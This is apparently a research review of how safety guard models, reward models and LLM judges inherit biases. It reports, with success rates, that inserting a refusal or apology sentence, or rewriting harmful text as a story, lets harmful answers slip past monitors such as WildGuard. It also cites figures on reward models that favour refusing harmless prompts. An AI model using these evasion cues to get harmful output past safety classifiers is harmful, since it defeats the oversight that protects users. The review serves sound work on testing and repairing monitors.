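Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it should preserve more of the backbone's biases than fine-tuning does. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) compared gender bias in the raw next-word predictions of Llama, Mistral and Falcon models with bias in their answers to multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the correlation was at least 0.94 for every model.

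A high correlation means the same occupations are the most biased, but the biases can still shrink. Prompting cut the average bias of Llama 3 70B from 22% to 10%. Sivakumar and colleagues also found that instruction tuning reduced bias somewhat but left its pattern largely intact. They did not test fine-tuned classifiers.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a more controlled test of 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number sways an estimate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the data developed for the other, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

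Models with the same backbone had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Grouping models by backbone scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation. Both scores are low, so the backbone was the stronger influence but far from the only one. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

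They found that both pretrained models scored close to zero on one bias, in which a conclusion's believability affects judgements of whether an argument is valid. After fine-tuning on its own data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50, and most of the models with swapped data kept their backbone's direction. A backbone can therefore influence which bias emerges during fine-tuning even if it shows almost none beforehand, which makes it harder to check a backbone in advance.

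These results are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues, because a toxicity dataset labels the behaviour being tested, whereas general instruction data contain little evidence about anchoring. Guard models are more like the toxicity classifiers, since their developers train them directly on harm labels. A backbone's bias would be most likely to survive in rare combinations, such as an apology followed by dangerous instructions.

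### Which checkpoints guard models start from

*TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists these backbone families and training-set sizes for common guards:

| Guard | Backbone family | Parameters | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 | 7B | 13,997 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 | 8B | Not listed |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 8B and 1B | Not listed |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 | 12B | Not listed |
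| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B | 10,500 |
| WildGuard | Mistral v0.3 | 7B | 86,759 |
| Nemotron guard | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 514,617 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | GPT-OSS | 20B | Not listed |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | 0.6B to 8B | 1.19 million |

The family names don't show whether a guard started from a pretrained or a chat-trained version of the model, and this is clear for only two of these guards. The generative version of Qwen3Guard started from an instruction-tuned backbone, and WildGuard started from the pretrained Mistral 7B (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*). Because WildGuard's backbone had no preference training, any bias it shares with reward models must come from its fine-tuning data or from pretraining.

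The training sets differ in size by a factor of more than 100. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 preference pairs to overcome one difference between backbones, and ShieldGemma and the first Llama Guard were trained on far fewer examples. The comparison is loose, because a harm label gives more direct evidence about harm than a preference pair does about freedom and love. Still, a small training set provides fewer opportunities to remove a cue inherited from the backbone.

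Rao and colleagues tried several backbones for WildGuard and found only small differences in performance, which they took as a sign that the training data mattered most. The Qwen team also saw an effect of training data when doubling the proportion of safe examples made their guard more permissive on borderline cases. But two guards with the same average accuracy can respond very differently to an added apology, and Rao and colleagues did not report testing their backbones for this.

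### Monitors that share the policy's activations

Some safety classifiers use the network of the model they monitor. *PGuard* (2026) calls these native guardrails, and calls those that run a separate model external. Native guardrails add little computation because the monitored model has already done most of what they need.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two classifier designs at Anthropic. The first is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the policy's internal activations and turns it into a probability of harm. The second is a copy of the policy's last layer, retrained as a classifier while the rest of the network stays unchanged. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons.

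Averaging the activations over a long prompt can bury a short dangerous passage. Their best low-cost probe instead scores each token and keeps a running average,

average after token t = 0.5 × (score of token t) + 0.5 × (previous average)

and takes the highest value it reaches. If three consecutive tokens score 0.9 and all the others score 0, the running average peaks at about 0.79, however long the prompt is.

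This probe adds almost no compute and performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the policy. The single retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that uses 25% as much. It also did much better on unfamiliar attacks than expected from its error on the training distribution, probably because it could use the larger model's representations. A classifier can therefore benefit from its backbone as well as inherit bias from it.

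A probe depends heavily on what the policy represents. If the policy's activations for polite wording and for harmless content point in similar directions, a probe that learns one will respond partly to the other, unless its training examples separate them. A retrained last layer is more flexible, but it still receives the same activations. Shared activations may also give the policy and its monitor the same blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be less robust to direct attacks than separate classifiers, partly because probes are built into the model under attack. Their tests, however, used attacks aimed at other classifiers.

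### The missing comparison

The cleanest way to test what a safety classifier inherits from preference training would be to fine-tune the same classifier from a reward model and from that model's backbone, then compare how the two versions respond to the same cues. A limited search found no study that does this.

Cunningham and colleagues made the nearest comparison, training some classifiers from raw pretrained models and others from a model already trained to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The largest classifier of the second kind performed best. They measured only how well the classifiers detected dangerous prompts, not whether length, tone or apologies changed the verdicts. Testing both kinds for those effects would be informative, but it could not isolate the role of preference training, because turning a pretrained model into an assistant also involves other kinds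 of training.

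## Refusal wording learned as a sign of safety

WildGuard's backbone had no preference training, yet adding one refusal sentence to a harmful answer can make WildGuard miss harm it would otherwise catch. This is probably because every refusal of a harmful request in its training data is labelled "unharmful", so the guard could learn to recognise refusals instead of checking for harm.

### How refusals and harmless labels come to coincide

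A guard that judges answers needs training examples of both harmless and harmful answers to dangerous requests. Safety-trained assistants usually refuse such requests, so they are an easy source of harmless answers. Developers often get the harmful ones from less restricted models. Unless someone deliberately mixes the two sources, refusal wording appears almost entirely in the harmless class.

To build WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, Rao and colleagues sent synthetic prompts to eight language models, adding an instruction either to refuse or to comply. The models included three from the uncensored Dolphin family as well as ordinary assistants such as GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then labelled the answers, and the researchers re-sorted any that did not match the instruction. In a check of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 95% of the refusal labels but only 82% of the labels for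 harmful answers.

Feng and colleagues counted how often each combination of the two kinds of label occurs among answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training set for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Type of answer | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
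| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A rule that labels every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would be right for 89% of these answers in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. A guard could therefore classify most answers to harmful prompts correctly without learning much about harm.

The zero in WildGuardMix comes partly from how compliance is defined. Rao and colleagues count an answer that refuses and then helps as compliance, so any harmful answer of this kind would be among the 8,341. The audit counted labels, so some harmful answers may still contain refusal wording. GPT-4 also wrote answers for the dataset that comply but add caveats or warnings, because an early classifier had mislabelled such cases. But most of these answer harmless prompts, so they would rarely have taught the guard that cautious wording can accompany harmful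 content.

Ordinary tests don't expose the problem, because refusals and harmless labels largely coincide there too. Some guards don't classify whether an answer is a refusal, so Rao and colleagues counted their "safe" verdicts as refusals. With this crude conversion, Llama Guard 2 achieved an F1 score of 82.2 for detecting refusals on harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix test set.

### What a refusal sentence does to nine guards

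To separate the two, Feng and colleagues inserted a refusal sentence into harmful answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences on each answer and measured the detection failure rate:

detection failure rate = (harmful answers flagged at first, but passed after at least one refusal sentence) / (all harmful answers)

The detection failure rate is the share of all harmful answers that the guard catches at first but misses once a refusal sentence is added. If a guard catches 70 of 100 harmful answers and the refusal sentence gets 20 of those 70 through, the rate is 20%, although the guard has lost 29% of its catches. Because the denominator includes answers the guard missed from the start, a guard that catches very little can't have a high rate.

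Any inserted sentence might change a few verdicts, so the researchers repeated the test with three control sentences. One introduced the requested information, another mentioned safety considerations, and the third stated an unrelated fact. The results below are for sentences inserted at the start of the 282 harmful answers in WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix.

| Guard | Training data | Caught at first (%) | Failure rate, refusal (%) | Failure rate, control (%) |
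|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4 | 37.72 | 0.71 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1 | 21.71 | 4.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2 | 18.09 | 4.61 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5 | 15.96 | 5.67 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6 | 8.87 | 4.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4 | 6.38 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2 | 6.03 | 3.90 |
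| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3 | 5.57 | 5.28 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9 | 4.93 | 3.55 |

Someone who could try all three refusal sentences would reduce WildGuard's recall from 67% to about 30%. The control sentences had almost no effect, so the refusal itself must matter. In a further test, incomplete refusals changed fewer verdicts than complete ones, and a fragment that contained some of the same words without refusing changed none.

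The evidence is much weaker for the larger guards with undisclosed data. For Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B, refusal sentences raised the failure rate only about two points more than the controls did, a difference of six answers. Llama Guard 3 8B failed more often on the Aegis2 test set, at 12.2%, but there are control results only for WildGuardTest, so it is unclear how much of that rate comes from the refusal. WildGuard's failure rate on Aegis2 was 54.8%, far more than inserted text alone is likely to explain.

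Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. Feng and colleagues compared two sizes each of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on two datasets, with the refusal sentence in three positions. The smaller version had the higher failure rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 6 to 7.5 points depending on the family. Control sentences affected both sizes about equally, so the smaller guards are not simply less stable. A small model may recognise refusals almost as well as a large one but have more trouble recognising harm, and so rely more on refusal wording. Recall on unmodified answers is a poor guide to this vulnerability. Llama Guard 3 1B caught slightly more of the harmful ones than the 8B version did.

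One possible explanation is that the guard misclassifies the whole answer as a refusal and correctly treats refusals as harmless. Five of the guards give a separate verdict on refusal, so Feng and colleagues could check this. When a refusal sentence flipped WildGuard's harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict from "compliance" to "refusal" 62% of the time, compared with 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B. In the remaining cases, the refusal verdict didn't change to match, so misclassifying the answer as a refusal can't be the whole explanation.

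### Why the Aegis2 guards may be less affected

The two guards with Aegis2 data had failure rates close to their control rates. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia report that most of the dataset's answers came from Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early model that complied with many harmful requests. This left too few refusals, so they had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 harmless answers to such requests. Some refuse directly, but others offer a different kind of help, explain the possible consequences, give educational information or steer the conversation towards a safer topic.

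More varied harmless answers could weaken the shortcut, even without adding harmful answers that contain refusals. In WildGuardMix, 82% of the harmless answers to harmful prompts are refusals, so a guard can label most of them correctly by recognising refusals, without learning what else makes an answer harmless. If many harmless answers contained no stock refusal, the guard would have to learn other signs. But it would still need examples of harmful content after a refusal to learn that the two can occur together.

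It's unclear whether Aegis2 contains such examples. Feng and colleagues audited the other two datasets because those have separate labels for refusal and harm. In Aegis2, human annotators labelled whole conversations, and when they judged one unsafe, three language models voted on whether the answer itself was harmful. Under the labelling rules, a refusal should count as safe. Ghosh and colleagues chose the three models and their prompts for their agreement with WildGuard, the guard that later proved most vulnerable to refusal sentences. If copying WildGuard's judgements were enough to pass on the shortcut, the Aegis2 guards should have shown more of it. The texts a guard learns from may therefore matter more than which model labelled them. However, the voting models agreed with WildGuard on ordinary answers, where the shortcut would seldom have caused an error.

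The Aegis2 guards may also treat Gemma's writing style as a sign of safety, because Gemma wrote thousands of the harmless answers and Mistral wrote most of the others. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on PRISM learned this kind of authorship cue. The test wouldn't reveal this shortcut because it inserted a refusal sentence into harmful answers without testing for the effect of authorship.

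The comparison between datasets is observational, and WildGuard and the Aegis2 guards also differ in their backbones, label sources and training tasks. WildGuard, GuardReasoner and Qwen3Guard all give a verdict on refusal, while the two Nemotron guards don't. Learning to give that verdict might make refusal wording more prominent in a guard's internal representations, but this can't explain everything, because Llama Guard 3 1B gives no refusal verdict and still had a failure rate of 18%. Comparing guards with the same backbone family helps a little. Llama Guard 3 8B and the 8B Nemotron guard both build on Llama 3.1 8B, and their failure rates on WildGuardTest differ by less than a percentage point. A direct test would train the same backbone on WildGuardMix with and without added examples of harmful answers that contain refusals, but Feng and colleagues did not do this.

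### A training objective that covers the whole answer

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual training objective encourages shortcuts. A guard trained only to predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" can use any feature that separates the two classes, and isn't trained to account for the rest of the text. Their guard instead estimates how likely the text is under each label, then compares the two. They trained it on 40,000 examples, about 29% from WildGuardMix and the rest from Aegis2.

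In this approach, each word contributes to the score. Suppose a refusal sentence has ten words, each of which moves the score by 1 towards "safe", and the harmful text after it has 200 words, each of which moves the score by 0.1 towards "unsafe". The harmful text contributes 20 points and the refusal only 10, so the verdict is still "unsafe". If the harmful text had only 50 words, it would contribute 5 points and the verdict would be "safe".

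The new guard raised fewer false alarms than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard on harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words. But Lek and colleagues did not test how it handles added refusals. As the example shows, a strong enough association between refusals and safe answers could still mislead it.

### Removing the shortcut from a trained guard

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair existing guards without retraining them, by finding and switching off the parts of the network that produce the mistaken verdicts. These parts were attention heads, which move information between words, and neurons in the layers that process each word's representation.

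They gave each part an on/off switch and left the guard's weights unchanged. One version of the network used the parts that were switched on, and another used the rest. The researchers adjusted the switches so that the first version gave the guard's normal verdicts and the second reproduced the mistakes caused by refusal sentences, with a penalty for switching off too many parts. For each guard, they used up to 300 examples of such mistakes, plus 150 ordinary refusals and compliant answers to preserve normal behaviour. They then permanently removed the switched-off parts, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total.

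Across the seven guards without Aegis2 data, the repair cut the average detection failure rate from 16.39% to 3.44% on WildGuardTest, from 20.35% to 4.14% on the Aegis2 test set, and from 17.00% to 4.00% on BeaverTails. The guards still recognised real refusals almost as well as before, with F1 scores for that task changing by at most about two points. On WildGuardTest, the average F1 score for harm fell by 0.3 points, and average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%.

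Recall rose while F1 stayed stable, so precision must have fallen. The reported scores imply the following numbers of false alarms among the 1,406 harmless answers in WildGuardTest.

| Guard | Failure rate before and after repair (%) | False alarms before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7 → 2.9 | 29 → 47 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 → 11.7 | 42 → 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 → 8.5 | 42 → 44 |
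| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1 → 0.4 | 79 → 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4 → 0.4 | 37 → 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9 → 0.4 | 68 → 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0 → 0.0 | 69 → 72 |

False alarms more than doubled for both versions of Llama Guard 3. These guards had become more likely to flag answers in general, which by itself would make a refusal sentence less likely to get a harmful answer through. Some of their improvement may therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging. Qwen3Guard 8B's repair looks much more specific, because its failures disappeared while its false alarms barely changed. WildGuard raised 18 more false alarms, but the number of harmful answers that a refusal sentence could get past it fell from about 106 to 8.

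The researchers used the same three refusal sentences to find the faulty parts and to test the repair. The repair still worked when they moved those sentences elsewhere in the answer, but the tests don't show whether it works for refusals with different wording. The choice of which parts to remove also matters. When Feng and colleagues removed only neurons from WildGuard, its failure rate fell to zero, but its F1 score for harm dropped from 75.9 to 41.6.

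### How reward models score refusals

Tests of reward models have a similar gap. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original RewardBench, whose safety section contains 740 pairs of answers. In 200 of these, the prompt asks for something dangerous or offensive, the better answer is a refusal from GPT-3.5, and the worse one is a harmful answer from a Dolphin model. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 because its refusals were more varied and detailed than GPT-4's. Another 154 pairs use XSTest prompts that an assistant should refuse, and 136 use questions that a responsible assistant shouldn't answer.

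The remaining 250 pairs test for excessive refusal. Their prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, and the better answer complies while the worse one refuses. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get all 250 wrong, so its overall safety score could not exceed about 66%.

A reward model could still do well on the benchmark without checking the answers for harm. It could classify the prompt as dangerous or not, then score the refusal higher if it is and the compliant answer higher if it isn't. To rule this out, the benchmark would need pairs in which a harmful answer also contains a refusal, like those Feng and colleagues made for guards.

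Some of the 2024 reward models favored compliance with dangerous requests, while others favored refusal of harmless ones. UltraRM-13B chose the refusal in only 18% of the pairs with dangerous requests but preferred the compliant answer in 94.8% of the pairs with harmless prompts. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model that Lambert and colleagues used as a reward model, chose the refusal in 93% of the dangerous pairs but the compliant answer in only 41.6% of the harmless ones. Preference data probably caused some of these differences. Two versions of the Zephyr chat model, which differed only in how their developers had filtered the preference data, scored 74.3% and 61.0% on the safety section.

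A more recent study compared the kinds of refusal that reward models and people prefer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States to rate 3,840 chatbot answers. Each participant read a question along with a harmless or malicious motive for asking it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The participant then saw an answer that complied fully or used one of four kinds of refusal:

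- a direct refusal without an explanation
- a refusal that gave a reason
- a refusal that offered related information instead
- partial compliance, meaning a general answer without actionable details or any explicit refusal

Participants preferred full compliance, whatever their assigned motive. Compared with full compliance, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points on a seven-point scale, a refusal with alternative information by 2.74, a refusal with a reason by 2.68 and partial compliance by only 1.41. Participants also considered partial compliance the most ethically appropriate of the four refusals.

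Zheng and colleagues then scored the same kinds of answer with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance often ranked lowest among the refusals. When the prompt stated a malicious motive, several reward models gave their highest score to the direct refusal, which people liked least. On a second set of 440 questions that sound harmful, however, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

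Reward models that favour explicit refusals over equally safe answers may be rewarding the wording itself. The study can't establish this because the answers also differ in content. A vague answer may deserve a lower score because it is evasive, and an answer that partly complies with a malicious request still helps the user a little. User satisfaction is also a poor standard for safety when people playing a malicious role prefer a chatbot that does what they ask. Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in the refusal wording would show whether the wording itself affects the score.

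### Whether reward models caused the imbalance

Reward models could have contributed to guards learning refusal wording as a sign of safety. If reward models favour explicit refusals, assistants trained against them would learn to write more of these refusals, which guard developers would then collect as harmless examples. This account fits the behaviour of the nine language models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which rarely chose partial compliance when a request was malicious.

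But the guard study doesn't test this chain. Rao and colleagues explicitly told the models to refuse, so a model that had learned to follow instructions without any preference training might have given much the same answers. People paid to write polite refusals would also have produced the same correlation. WildGuard's shortcut is good evidence that a bias can enter a guard through data associated with safety-trained models, even without a preference-trained backbone, but it doesn't show that a reward model put the bias there.

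The way assistants refuse is also changing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The method penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards safe help, including help that doesn't directly fulfil the request. GPT-5 refused outright less often than the earlier o3 model and gave more partial answers without actionable details. Guard datasets built from such models will probably contain more harmless answers without stock refusals, as Aegis2 does. Developers would still have to add harmful answers that contain refusals, since assistants trained this way will probably write few of them.

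## Preference-trained language models as safety judges

A prompted judge gets an instruction and no further training, so if an apology changes its verdict, the cause must be the prompt or something the model learned earlier. For a chat assistant, that earlier learning includes preference training, which makes prompted judges a natural place to look for bias inherited from it. The bias could also come from pretraining or from the example answers the model was trained on.

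### Judging one answer or comparing two

To have a model assess a single text, a developer writes a prompt containing a definition of harm, the text and a fixed choice of replies. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that defines harm by five categories, including self-harm and misinformation, and allows only the replies "YES-UNSAFE" and "NO-SAFE". The model computes a probability for each reply and, at the usual setting for judges, outputs the most probable one. A cue therefore mainly changes verdicts where the probabilities were already close, just as it mainly changes verdicts near the cut-off on a reward score.

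In a pairwise assessment, the prompt contains two answers to the same request, and the judge picks the safer one or declares a tie. A cue can affect the judgment if it appears in only one of the answers, and the order of the answers can affect it too.

Preference training could influence both kinds of verdict. A model rewarded for apologetic refusals may learn to associate apologies with good answers, and training on what to refuse may give it a fixed idea of harm that overrides the prompt. But preference training mainly changes which answers a model writes, so a model could apologise often without rating other models' answers higher for apologising.

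### Five cues and two tests

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant published the main study of pairwise safety judges in 2025. They tested 11 chat models from five families, released between late 2023 and mid-2024, on 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts. Half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, and the rest cover sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. The researchers tested five cues:

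- an apology and refusal placed before the answer
- a made-up authoritative source
- longer wording with the same meaning
- a closing offer of further help
- the order of the two answers

In the copy test, the judge compares an answer with a copy of that answer with the cue added. The correct verdict is always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy wins minus the percentage it loses, so it runs from −100 to 100. In the two-model test, the judge compares answers from two different assistants. The researchers add the cue to every answer from one assistant and measure how much its win rate changes.

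Each cell below gives the copy-test score, then the shift in the two-model test. For order, a positive number means the judge favours the answer shown first.

| Judge | Apology | Order | Fake source | Longer wording | Offer of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 / 15 | 5 / −4 | −10 / −3 | −25 / −1 | −14 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 13 | 0 / −15 | −4 / −7 | −14 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 / 12 | 1 / −23 | −7 / −5 | −9 / −1 | 2 / 0 |
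| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 / 10 | −11 / −29 | −16 / −5 | −12 / −1 | 10 / 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 / 6 | 9 / 18 | −19 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 5 / 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 / 12 | 64 / 4 | 2 / −1 | 1 / 0 | −1 / −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 / 4 | −1 / −16 | −4 / 0 | −5 / 0 | −17 / −1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 / 5 | 1 / −1 | −9 / −5 | −22 / −2 | 2 / 2 |
| Mistral Large | 39 / 1 | 0 / −12 | −3 / −5 | −5 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 / 1 | 0 / 13 | −2 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
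| Command R | −49 / −8 | −36 / 0 | −48 / −8 | 8 / −1 | −4 / 0 |

In the copy test, judges favoured the apology by up to 97 points. In the two-model test, the apology changed win rates by at most 15 points, while order changed them by up to 29. These shifts are too large to be noise. When the researchers repeated the same judgements, up to 5.7% of a judge's individual verdicts changed, but no win rate changed by more than one point.

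The effect of answer order on a judge's verdict is easier to correct than the effect of an apology, because a developer can run every comparison in both orders and average the results. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of an apology, which stays with its answer in either order.

### Why the two tests differ so much

In the copy test, the answers differ only in the cue, so even a slight preference for it can decide every comparison. The answers in the two-model test also differ in safety, so the cue changes the winner only when the answers were otherwise close.

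Suppose a judge's estimate of how much safer assistant A's answer is than assistant B's is spread evenly between −5 and +5 across the pairs. If an apology adds 1 to each of A's answers, A wins whenever the original gap was above −1, which raises its win rate from 50% to 60%. A bonus of 0.1 would raise it by only one point. In the copy test, either bonus would be enough to win every comparison, unless the judge treated such a small gap as a tie. This could be why Mistral Large scored 39 in the copy test but shifted by only one point in the other. Also, many answers to dangerous requests are already refusals, and a second apology probably adds little to those.

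For most judges, order bias shows the opposite pattern and is larger when the answers differ. Judges can easily recognise identical answers as a tie, but they have to choose between different ones, and order can decide close cases. GPT-4o mini had almost no order bias between identical answers, but a 23-point bias towards the second answer when the two answers came from different assistants.

The copy test is better for detecting a bias, and the two-model test is better for showing how that bias affects a ranking of assistants. Neither test measures how many harmful answers a judge would miss when it sees one answer at a time.

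### Results that count against simple inheritance

Seven of the 11 judges preferred the shorter copy of an answer, GPT-4 Turbo by 25 points, and longer wording moved no win rate by more than two points. If the judges had simply inherited the classic biases of reward models, they should have favoured longer answers.

This is weaker evidence against inheritance than it looks. The judges' prompt included a worked example that treated a short harmful answer and a wordier version of it as a tie, which directly taught them to ignore length. Newer reward models also often give padded answers lower scores, so the judges could have inherited a bias against padding.

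The results for the two Command R models are harder to explain simply. Command R marked apologetic copies down by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected. Both come from Cohere, where the researchers worked. Command R penalised the fake source almost as heavily as the apology, but marked copies with the closing offer down by only four points. It may have been penalising text added at the start of an answer, rather than apologies in particular.

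Some of Command R Plus's robustness may come from a tendency to declare ties. It scored close to zero on every cue in the copy test, but it agreed with human annotators only 62% of the time, the joint lowest rate among the judges, whose highest was 71%. The annotators were told to choose the better-written answer when two were equally safe, so a judge that often declared ties would have disagreed with them. Whatever the explanation, agreement with people did not predict robustness. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them more often, at 67%, and had the strongest apology bias of any judge.

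These results rule out a single bias shared by all preference-trained models, but each model may still have learned a different bias from its own preference data. Testing that would require versions of the same model before and after preference training, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not have. They also did not ask people to compare the apologetic copies with the originals, so it is unknown whether human raters have the same bias.

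*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that a leading Skywork reward model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, were both highly susceptible to several of the same kinds of bias. Such side-by-side tests don't settle the matter either, because the models could have acquired these biases separately.

### Repeats on newer judges

All 11 of those judges have since been superseded. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest repeat. Its judges assessed one answer at a time. The researchers placed a short refusal, followed by a hypothetical framing, before each of 300 harmful answers and counted how many of each judge's correct "unsafe" verdicts changed to "safe". They also ran each judge three times on the unaltered answers and counted how often the three verdicts differed.

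| Judge | Verdicts flipped by the refusal (%) | Verdicts that varied without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini with a content-only prompt | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, was vulnerable in both this study and the earlier one. For the other three models, the effect was no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Some added text made Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, stricter. With an opening disclaimer, it caught ten harmful answers that it had missed and still caught all those it had caught before.

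The two results for GPT-4o mini come from the same weights with different prompts. In both prompts, the researchers instructed the judge to disregard tone, and the one that failed also included a warning that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe. The better prompt was shorter and focused only on whether the answer contained specific, actionable harmful content. So a bias in a model's weights can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the prompt. The shorter prompt did produce a few more false positives. When the researchers added a closing lecture about danger to harmless refusals, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 2.3% of them with this prompt and 0.4% with the other.

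The effect also varied by subject. With the weaker prompt, the refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts on disinformation, the category that includes the chemtrail tweets, but none of its 17 verdicts on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. They couldn't separate the effect of the refusal from that of the hypothetical framing. They also tested only small and mid-sized models, so it is still unknown how the strongest judges of 2026 respond.

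Broader evidence on length and order comes from judgements of general quality instead of safety. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) reports tests of 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

 

The correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This measure doesn't hold quality fixed, so it can't isolate the effect of padding. Order bias varied far more between judges. Across comparisons run in both orders, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

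The apology may be becoming outdated as a cue. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models apologise less when they refuse. OpenAI's refusals, for example, shifted towards moral evaluation and redirection between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3. A judge that ignores apologies might still be influenced by the newer wording.

### Harmful answers in a different style

A change of style can also change a judge's verdict, even when no refusal is added. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news or as a story. A person who relabelled the rewritten answers agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time.

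The story style raised a HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 0.12 to 0.36, ShieldGemma's from 0.50 to 0.70, and WildGuard's from 0.02 to 0.12. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful answers in this style but raised more false alarms. Bullet points changed little.

There were only 50 harmful answers, so a rise of 0.24 amounts to 12 answers. Rewriting instructions as a story may also make them vaguer, which a harmful-or-harmless label wouldn't show. The four systems the paper calls judges are all fine-tuned classifiers from 2024 or earlier. The results show that style can mislead safety classifiers, but they provide little evidence about prompted assistants or preference training.

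### Judges that keep their own definition of harm

Preference training might also affect a judge's criteria for harm. In June 2026, Alloula and colleagues tested this indirectly by changing the definition of harm in the prompt. They used ten general models (the newest were GPT-5.2 and Cohere's Tiny Aya) and three guard models as judges. The main test used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese.

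Removing the definition changed average accuracy by no more than about two points, so the judges evidently had a similar definition already. The researchers then tried two new ones. One counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. The other counted any mention of a listed topic as unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%.

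To check whether the judges had failed to understand the definitions, the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked for "category 1" or "category 2" under the same rules. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts. For the definition that reversed self-harm and sexual content, balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. But when the judges assessed the assistants' answers under the stricter definition, relabelling lowered balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing.

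Most judges could also follow an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. But when the researchers tested this rule on ordinary harmful requests, all of which should have counted as safe, the Claude models and Tiny Aya got 15–45% wrong. The word "unsafe" seems to carry a definition that the prompt can't fully replace.

Alloula and colleagues attribute this to safety training after pretraining. That is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without that training, and a model could also learn from ordinary text what people usually call unsafe.

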